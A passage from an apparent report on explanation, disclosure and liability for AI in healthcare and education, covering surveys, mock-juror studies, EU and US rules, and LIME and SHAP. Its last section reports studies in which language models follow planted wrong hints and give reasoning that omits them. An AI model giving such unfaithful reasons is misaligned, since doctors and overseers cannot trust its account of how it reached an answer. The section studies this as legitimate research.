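One group compared the kidney decision to a lottery, whose winner only needs to know that she has won. That may be true of a patient who gets a kidney, but it is less convincing for Tom, who was 57th in the queue and wanted to know why. The jurors also thought a doctor's job included telling the patient the decision and answering questions about it. They were willing to do without an explanation of the software, but they still expected the patient to have someone to ask.

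The contrast between medicine and the other fields is less certain than the vote counts suggest. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The organizers also set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, which real systems may not require. The two juries also differed on recruitment, where Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B.

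### From job applicants to students

Neither jury considered grades, but some of the jurors' comments about job applicants also apply to students. The jurors thought an explanation would help a rejected applicant do better next time. One complained that an applicant rejected by system B might learn that he had not met the essential criteria, but not which ones. A student who learns only that "structure" lowered her essay mark is in much the same position.

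The jurors' doubt that there is one best candidate also applies to essay marks, since two competent examiners can reasonably disagree. It applies less to a multiple-choice exam with an agreed answer key, where a student would probably care more about accuracy and may need no explanation beyond a list of the questions she got wrong.

Still, adults' responses to an imagined job application are poor evidence of how fair students would find an AI-assisted grade. Researchers could test this directly by giving students the same mark from the same system, with reasons for only half of the students. They would also have to compare high marks with low ones, because students with low marks have more cause to look for faults in the reasons and those with high marks may hardly read them. If reasons did make a grade seem fairer, the researchers would need to check whether bad reasons had the same effect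 as good ones.

### Why choice experiments give a different answer

Choice experiments in health care often find more support for explanations than the juries did. In these experiments, also called conjoint analysis, people choose between imaginary systems that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts the juries with a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explainability had a relative importance of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. About 42% of patients said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

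A 2025 survey in Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found that responsibility mattered most to respondents (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). They preferred systems whose suggestions could be explained like a doctor's, and they wanted the doctor to be responsible for treatment decisions.

These percentages are easy to misread. Researchers normally calculate the importance of a feature from the difference in appeal, or utility, between its best and worst versions:

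importance of a feature = its utility range ÷ the sum of all features' utility ranges

Suppose the utility ranges are 3 for explanation, 2 for accuracy and 5 for responsibility, and the imaginary systems are between 90% and 95% accurate. Explanation then has an importance of 30% and accuracy 20%. If the systems were instead between 70% and 95% accurate, and each point of accuracy was worth the same, the range for accuracy would be 10. Its importance would rise to about 56%, and that of explanation would fall to about 17%, although nobody's preferences had changed.

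So a higher percentage for explainability doesn't mean that patients would accept any loss of accuracy to get it. The UK jurors faced a starker choice, between a system that performed worse than human experts and one that performed better. Support for explainability tends to be strongest when the question mentions no trade-off. Van der Veer and her co-authors cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked the physicians to give up accuracy for it.

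### Being told that a doctor used AI

Many recent surveys ask whether patients want to know that AI was involved, which is a simpler question than whether they want an explanation. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. According to Ashoo's *Disclosure Without Control* (2026), the survey took place in June 2026 and had 3,488 respondents.

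People most wanted to know about AI's role in tasks that affect medical decisions. About 81% wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis, compared with 72% for taking notes during an appointment and 56% for scheduling one. Most (63%) also wanted more say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. People can want this and still support the use of AI. In a survey of hospital patients in 43 countries, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% had a positive attitude towards facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis.

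Few patients know enough about the use of AI in their care to ask their doctor about it. Only 16% of Pew's respondents said a provider had ever used it in their care, and 46% were not sure. Ashoo compares the 16% with a 2026 American Medical Association survey that put physicians' use of AI at 81%. The two figures measure different things, since a physician may use AI for only some patients, and the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practices used. But many patients have probably had AI-informed care without knowing it.

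In interviews and focus groups, some patients wanted to be told about the use of AI in their care and others did not. One man in a 2026 study of prostate cancer diagnosis, *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, said he wouldn't ask a plumber which tools he used either. Another patient wanted to be told, so that he would know the opinion was the physician's own but influenced by AI. People with dementia and their carers were similarly divided in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers towards the use* of generative AI in medication reviews. One carer said they would trust a family doctor more for taking the time to explain what the computer showed. A person with dementia was content to leave the checking to the National Health Service.

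The second prostate patient wanted to know how much of the opinion was the physician's own. He could not learn that from a consent-form notice that the clinic used AI.

### Mock jurors and doctors who override the system

In mock-juror experiments, people judge a decision after it has gone wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, presented 2,000 US adults with a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

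In the newer experiment, a patient called Ella has ovarian cancer and suffers harm from her chemotherapy. The AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the decision "could have been made by other reasonably careful medical practitioners". The average ratings were as follows:

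| AI advice and physician's response | US laypeople (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German laypeople (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings, which Tacconelli and colleagues call statistically equivalent. That is a strong word for the German physicians' ratings, because the test ruled out only differences larger than half a standard deviation. In this group that is about 0.7 points, roughly the same as the drop in ratings for rejecting standard advice. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally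 found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable.

People judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had overlooked a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when the AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the system had found it.

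When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the system's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

A follow-up by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI result. In the case participants read, the radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 (74.7%) decided against the radiologist. Of the 140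 who read that the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand, 74 (52.9%) did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the first group was almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts give about 41%.

The gap of 22 percentage points is large, but its cause is unclear. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view, or just for looking twice. A version of the study with both readings after the AI result would help separate these explanations. It is also unknown whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI system misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

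These experiments varied the advice, the physician's response, the error rates and the number of readings, but none tested whether the verdict changes when the physician records a reason for disagreeing. To test this, researchers could tell half the jurors that the radiologist had attributed a bright area, in writing, to an old calcification visible on last year's scan. Such a note might persuade jurors that the radiologist had taken the warning seriously. It might also backfire, because the patient's lawyer could attack a specific reason that turned out to be wrong.

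In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one of ten physicians interviewed worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice could affect their liability. All ten worried that physicians would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could be negligent.

Every vignette ended in harm, so the experiment measures only the chance of liability once harm has occurred, as Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge. It does not show that a physician who wants to avoid lawsuits should always follow the system, because a physician who is right to override the advice may prevent harm. Suppose that always following a system harms 10 patients in 1,000, that every harmed patient sues, and that courts hold the physician liable in half of the cases. If careful overriding reduces the number harmed to six but raises the share of cases ending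 in liability to three-quarters, the expected number of successful claims falls from 5 to 4.5.

Asking the jurors which reasons had persuaded them would not be enough, because they may not know. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US mock jurors divided fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. Some then learned of a legal rule under which compensation changes abruptly when a party's share of the fault crosses a threshold. They seldom changed their findings of fault in response. When they did, they tended to defend the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule. Comparing the verdicts of randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on jurors knowing what moved them.

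### Wanting reasons and being owed them

Survey answers also may not predict what patients would do. Someone who tells Pew that she wants to know about AI in her diagnosis may not raise it in a ten-minute appointment, and a mock juror who would give up explanations for accuracy may want one if a hospital refuses him a kidney. To find out, researchers would have to observe whether patients ask for reasons, read them and use them to question a decision.

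An explanation that people want does not necessarily help them. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes dermatology experiments in which laypeople deferred to AI most when a language model explained the diagnosis, and were more confident about their wrong answers. A patient who asks for this kind of explanation may then find a mistake harder to notice.

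A preference does not establish a duty either. In Pew's survey, 86% of White adults but 64% of Black adults wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis, yet doctors clearly don't owe Black patients less disclosure. Black respondents were also about twice as likely to say they were not sure, which may reflect less information about AI or less confidence that being told would change anything. A doctor can skip an explanation if the patient herself declines it, but not because people in her group were less likely to want one.

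Preferences still carry some weight, because if most patients would want to know something before agreeing to a treatment, that is evidence that it matters to the decision. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) makes a legal argument of this kind, based on what a reasonable patient would consider material. It proposes requiring doctors to acknowledge AI when it contributes meaningfully to a diagnosis or treatment decision, but not requiring them to explain how the software works.

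## What laws and professional rules require

A duty on doctors to acknowledge AI would add to a large and uneven body of rules. Some require software companies to tell hospitals what their products do. Others require insurers to tell patients why they won't pay, and professional codes make doctors answerable for their own judgement. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, where responsibilities for designing, checking and correcting these systems are often unclear even when there is plenty of law. A hospital can follow every rule about its software and still have nobody who can tell a patient why she got a particular treatment.

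### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The best-known right to an explanation comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human review the case and can contest the decision. Article 15 lets anyone facing such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the organization normally has a month to reply.

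Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant an account of the individual decision or only a general description of the software. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the agency should hand over CK's data, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, as a check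 on the agency's answer.

The CJEU instead held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that let CK "understand and challenge" the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would achieve this. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

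Suppose an agency averages three scores out of 100 and accepts customers who average at least 60. A customer with scores of 80, 70 and 15 averages 55. The agency could tell her that the 15 came from a recent change of address, and that a 30 would have been enough. She would then know what to dispute if she hadn't moved, but she still wouldn't know why moving should count against anyone.

The right is weaker when a person takes part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports. That might well cover a school that sent every flagged student to compulsory summer school, but probably not the physics teacher who checks the flag against his student's work. The student could still ask for a copy of her data, which would normally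 include the flag, but Article 22 would not require the teacher to give her his own reasons.

### The EU's AI Act in schools and hospitals

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, such as the school or hospital that uses it. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias and override them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes.

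These duties help a teacher give reasons, but a school could meet them without telling a student why she failed. Article 86 partly addresses this. It applies when a deployer's decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, though Article 86 does not require the decision to be right. If she asked about an essay mark, the school might reply that the software proposed 54, but the teacher read the essay and gave it 58 because the software had missed two sources.

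Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, has four entries for education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Essay-scoring software is included because it evaluates learning outcomes. It is less clear whether early-warning systems are included, because predicting that a student will fail is not quite the same as evaluating what she has learned. Software that looks for AI-written text in homework may also fall outside the list, since the entry on misconduct concerns tests.

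Most high-risk medical AI is classed that way because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor follows a device's advice on chemotherapy has no rights under it. A patient could invoke it against some other systems, because Annex III includes software that sorts emergency patients or helps a public authority decide who is eligible for health services.

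The EU has postponed most of these duties. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including education, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim was to make technical standards and guidelines available before companies had to comply.

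It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. A school could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, a student would be safer relying on the GDPR or the school's own appeal procedure.

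### American rules on clinical software

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 86. In health care, one of its main provisions on reasons helps determine whether a product is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, even if it explains its recommendations well.

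The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on this test in January 2026. It expects developers to state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the evidence behind it, and to describe in plain language how it works. The professional should also be able to see which facts about her patient the software used. The FDA generally treats software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because a doctor has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its 2022 guidance also treated giving a single recommendation as a sign that software was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

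The rationale for treatment Y might pass this test, since the doctor can look up the kidney result and read the guideline, but a bare risk score probably would not. The developer of software that fails can still market it as a device, usually after satisfying the FDA that it is safe and effective. The law therefore allows software on the basis of either reasons that a professional can check or evidence of performance that a regulator has checked, without settling which side of the philosophical dispute is right.

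An exempt product may perform badly. Cognizant's article cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation. Because hospitals used it as decision-support software, the FDA had not cleared it, and only the hospitals oversaw it. The statutory test also concerns what the doctor can review, and does not require her to review anything or tell the patient what she found.

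Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, the data used to develop it, its performance in outside tests and the developer's checks for fairness. This information could give a doctor good reason to doubt a tool's advice about an 85-year-old, for example by showing that nobody had tested it on patients over 80, but it would not explain why the tool gave that advice.

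In December 2025 the US health department proposed deleting these "model card" requirements to reduce costs for developers. Without them, hospitals would have to get the information through their contracts, which is probably easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic.

### Decisions to refuse coverage

Health insurers come closer to owing patients a justification. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to consider a patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that plans may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but a plan would break the rule if its algorithm based decisions on a larger data set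 instead of the patient's own circumstances.

Suppose software compares a woman recovering from a broken hip with 10,000 earlier patients and predicts that she will need 16 days in a nursing facility. The plan can't stop paying on day 17 based on that prediction alone. It must check her notes to see whether she still needs the care. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it, and the plan must give the patient its specific reasons. Since January 2026, plans have had seven days to decide most requests to approve care in advance. The agency proposed separate safeguards for AI in late 2024 but decided in April 2025 not to adopt them, so patients still depend on these general rules.

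Several states also require insurers to have a person decide whether to refuse care. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. The insurer's letter must give the reasons for the decision and the criteria used. Any letter to the patient's doctor must also include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025.

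The telephone number is a small requirement, but it strongly supports justificatory agency because the patient's doctor can call the person who signed the refusal, object to a particular reason and hear a reply. The rule is less useful if that person signed a hundred refusals that day and remembers none of them. It also doesn't cover everyone, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

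In June 2026, members of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, adopted a policy against using autonomous or semiautonomous AI in place of physician review. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who said that insurers should disclose how their tools work, what evidence they rely on and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision. An insurer could meet all of these demands and still have refused coverage for a bad reason, but the physician would find that reason easier to identify.

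### A state law that covers both fields

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, gives people something close to a right to reasons. It applies when a company uses automated profiling to help make certain important decisions about a person, including whether she gets health services or a place in education. She can question the result and ask why the profiling led to the decision. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different result and what she could do next time. If the company used inaccurate data, she can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

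This goes further than the GDPR because it does not require the decision to be solely automated, but few patients or students will be able to use it. The statute exempts government bodies, health information protected by the main federal privacy law, and student records covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Many colleges also have until 2029 to comply. The statute therefore applies mostly to private companies, such as an online course provider that uses profiling to choose its students.

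FERPA gives families a narrower right. They can inspect a student's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, but they cannot use this procedure to argue that a teacher should have given a better grade. In an American public school, the mother whose daughter missed two problem sets while in hospital could ask the school to correct a record that showed the absences as unexplained. She could not use FERPA to argue that the early-warning system gives absences too much weight.

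### What professional bodies expect of doctors

Professional rules govern the doctor's decision, so they apply in much the same way with or without AI. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. Under its 2020 guidance on consent, a doctor who recommends an option should explain her reasons and tell the patient about reasonable alternatives. A British doctor who recommends treatment Y therefore owes her patient medical reasons for Y. Serious departures from the guidance can put her registration at risk.

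In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license physicians, published more specific advice in 2024. Under this advice, a physician who follows an AI system's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why. The advice is sensible on both points, but it creates more paperwork for the physician who disagrees, which might lead a busy physician to agree.

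The AMA added two nonbinding frameworks of its own in October 2026. One, released on 13 October, covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* lists its four questions: what the AI system does, what evidence shows that it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. Under the framework, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

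The other framework, released at the end of the month, applies this idea to liability by giving physicians, developers and health-care organizations separate responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the system's development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, which can leave the customer to pay for harm that a product causes.

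Under this approach, the doctor considering treatment Y would answer for failing to notice that the kidney result was out of date, if she could have checked it. The hospital would answer for connecting the software to an old laboratory feed, and the developer for a fault in how the software reads results. This division seems fair, but by itself it could leave the patient to piece together three partial accounts. Somebody, most naturally the hospital, would have to collect them for her.

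In November the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, as NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports. Physicians may want this protection because people in the mock-juror experiments judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that AI had found. But complete protection would cover a physician who ignored a correct warning for no reason as well as one who examined a warning and found it mistaken. A law that protected only physicians who recorded a reason at the time would avoid this problem, but it would require more paperwork.

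An earlier AMA policy holds that a system's explainability is no substitute for other evidence that it is safe and effective, such as randomized trials.

### Marks and examinations

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, said in an April 2024 policy paper that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement in marking. Ofqual was also concerned that AI could introduce bias and make it harder to see how examiners had arrived at a mark. It was more open to other uses, such as checking the quality of human marking.

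Teachers in the UK mark some coursework that counts towards qualifications. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, tells them that a person must read all of the work, decide the mark whatever an AI tool suggests, and remain responsible for that mark. Checking that a proposed mark looks plausible is not enough. A teacher who has read the whole essay can probably discuss it with the student, even if the teacher agrees with the software.

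When a student challenges a GCSE or A-level mark, another examiner reviews it. The reviewer must correct a mark that nobody could reasonably have given, but must not replace a reasonable mark with one she prefers. Like an appeal judge, she doesn't need to know what influenced the first examiner. If a board had let software influence the mark, the review could still correct an unreasonable result for this student. It would be much less likely to reveal that the software had taken two marks off every candidate with untidy handwriting, because each candidate's final mark might be reasonable on its own.

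### Describing a system, explaining a decision and justifying it

Many disputes about "transparency" involve people who are asking for different things. The woman with the broken hip provides a simple illustration. When her plan stops paying on day 17, her daughter asks why, and the plan could answer in any of these ways:

| Duty | A possible answer | Rules that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | "Our software predicts recovery times from the records of 10,000 earlier patients." | US rule on predictive tools in health records |
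| Explain the decision | "The software predicted 16 days. Our reviewer then stopped payment because a physiotherapist's note said your mother could walk safely." | GDPR Article 15, AI Act Article 86, Minnesota's privacy act |
| Justify the decision | "The plan covers this care only for patients who need skilled help every day. Your mother can walk safely and no longer does." | Medicare Advantage rules, California's law on refusals, GMC guidance |

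The developer can usually describe the software without knowing anything about the patient. To explain the decision, the plan needs to know what its reviewer relied on, which is difficult if nobody wrote it down. If the prediction affected the decision, the plan also needs to know what produced the prediction. Justifying the decision requires somebody who understands both the patient's condition and the coverage criteria.

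A plan may meet one duty and fail another. If the reviewer stopped payment to meet a monthly target, the plan might be able to justify the refusal from the woman's notes, but only an honest explanation would reveal the target. Regulators who want to prevent such targets therefore need the explanation, while the daughter may mainly care whether her mother still needs the bed.

Suppose the daughter now points out that the physiotherapist's note describes a different patient. The plan's explanations of its software and of what the reviewer did are still accurate, but its justification no longer holds. The plan should look at the right patient's notes and decide again.

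## Tests of whether an AI system's stated reasons match what produced its output

The daughter could read the physiotherapist's note and confirm that it described another patient. Suppose the software had also listed her mother's age and type of fracture as the main factors behind its prediction of 16 days. She could confirm both facts from the notes, but not that the prediction depended on them. To test that, somebody would have to change those facts in the software's input and see whether the prediction changed.

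A rationale can be plausible, grounded or faithful, and it can have one of these properties without the others. The rationale for treatment Y illustrates the difference.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it for treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Readers find the rationale convincing | Ask doctors what they think of it |
| Grounded | Its claims trace to a record, source or rule | Look up the kidney result and read the guideline |
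| Faithful | It matches what produced the recommendation | Change the kidney result and see whether Y still comes first |

### How feature attribution works

LIME, the method behind the explanation of Steve's refused loan, tries out small variations on a case. For a student flagged by an early-warning system, it would work like this:

1. It makes many altered copies of her record, for example with slightly higher or lower attendance.
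2. It runs the original model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real record.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the results, and the weights in that model become the explanation.

If f(z) is the original model's score for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score and w(z) is the weight of the copy, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum small:

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

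It also keeps g short enough for a person to read.

Suppose a model gives every student with at least 80% attendance a 10% risk of failing and every student with 60% or less a 60% risk, with risk rising in a straight line as attendance falls from 80% to 60%. A student with 70% attendance has a 35% risk, and LIME would correctly report that, near that point, each lost point of attendance adds 2.5 points of risk. If her teacher applied the same rule to a classmate with 90% attendance, the result would be a risk of minus 15%. The explanation also depends on how much LIME's altered copies of her record differ from the original. If the copies ranged evenly from 40% to 100% attendance and all counted equally, LIME's fitted line would be only about half as steep.

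SHAP, another common method, divides a score among features using Shapley values, a way from cooperative game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

A model might estimate a student's risk from two features, attendance and homework. A student who is typical on both has a 5% risk. Poor attendance alone raises it to 15%, missing homework alone raises it to 10%, and both together raise it to 40%, which is 35 percentage points above the typical student's risk.

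| Order of adding the features | Attendance | Homework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, then homework | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 35 |
| Homework, then attendance | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 35 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 | 35 |

For n features, the share of feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every group of the other features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S take the student's own values. Ten features already have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the average or uses a shortcut.

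These shares are correct for this student, but they are easy to misread. If she handed in her homework, her risk would fall from 40% to 15%, a larger drop than homework's 15-point share, because missing homework adds more risk when attendance is also poor. For a classmate with typical attendance, missing homework adds only 5 points. The shares also depend on which students she is compared with. In a school where poor attendance is typical, her score would start at 15%, and missing homework would account for all of the remaining 25 points.

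Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that no post hoc explanation of an opaque model can be known to be completely faithful, because if a simple stand-in demonstrably matched the original in every respect, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the stand-in. This is right about complete faithfulness, but a teacher may only need an explanation that is accurate for one student. If the explanation cites the student's attendance, for example, the school or the vendor can test it by changing the attendance figure and running the model again.

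Even a perfectly faithful attribution shows only what a score depends on and is not itself a normative reason. The teacher can learn from it that a student's score depends on her attendance, but his reason for offering extra help would be that she missed lessons she needs. If the attribution assigned the largest share of the score to her postcode, it could be just as faithful, and it would give him a reason to ignore the flag.

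### Planting a cue

Language models give their reasons in prose, with no shares to add up. Researchers commonly test whether these reasons are faithful by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, adding a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours D.
3. They pick out the cases in which the answer changes to D. Since only the cue is new, it very probably caused the change, although answers can also vary a little by chance.
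4. They check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

If the model switches to D and explains why the symptoms point to D without mentioning the expert, its stated reasoning omits something that affected the answer. The test can't show that stated reasoning is accurate, because a model may mention the cue and still misdescribe everything else.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces the early history of these tests. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often relied on hidden cues that they left out of their chain of thought. Chen and colleagues later found that models trained to reason at length also seldom revealed the hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) adapts their test, using six kinds of cue that all point to the same wrong answer. One is a Stanford professor's opinion, and another is an answer key obtained without authorization.

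In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave the test to three 2025 models, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The wrong hint simply stated that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
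| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

There is some reason to follow the hint, since a person who sets an exam normally knows the answers. But a reader who saw only medical arguments for the wrong option would not know that the hint had mattered. Claude's greater openness did not make it more accurate, but a doctor reading its explanation would have known what to question.

The same models resisted a cue that had misled earlier ones. When option B was the correct answer in all three worked examples, they hardly ever chose B by mistake on the next question. Test results from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

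Afolabi and colleagues also tested the stated reasons by removing them. Each model had quoted parts of the question as its reasons, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the stated reasons were rationalizations. They add that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the first rate covers only the few questions that a model had originally got wrong, just eight for ChatGPT, and average accuracy fell slightly after the deletions. The 10% figure is hard to interpret because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A fever can be one of a doctor's reasons for diagnosing pneumonia even if she would probably have made the same diagnosis from the cough and X-ray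 alone.

Users are much more likely to find a reference to what influenced a reasoning model's answer if they can read the "thinking" text that the model writes first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The thinking text referred to the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer did in about 33%. In 55.4% of cases only the thinking text referred to the hint, and in 11.8% neither did. The researchers searched for keywords, so some of these references may not show that the model acknowledged the hint's effect.

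Many doctors and teachers would see only the answer, or a summary of the thinking text. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a smaller model may write this summary, and that some products show only labels such as "evaluating". They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. This is good advice for anyone who would treat the reasons as a record of how the system reached its answer, but it goes too far for a doctor who treats them as claims to check, since she may learn of a kidney result she had overlooked.

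### Scores and comments on student work

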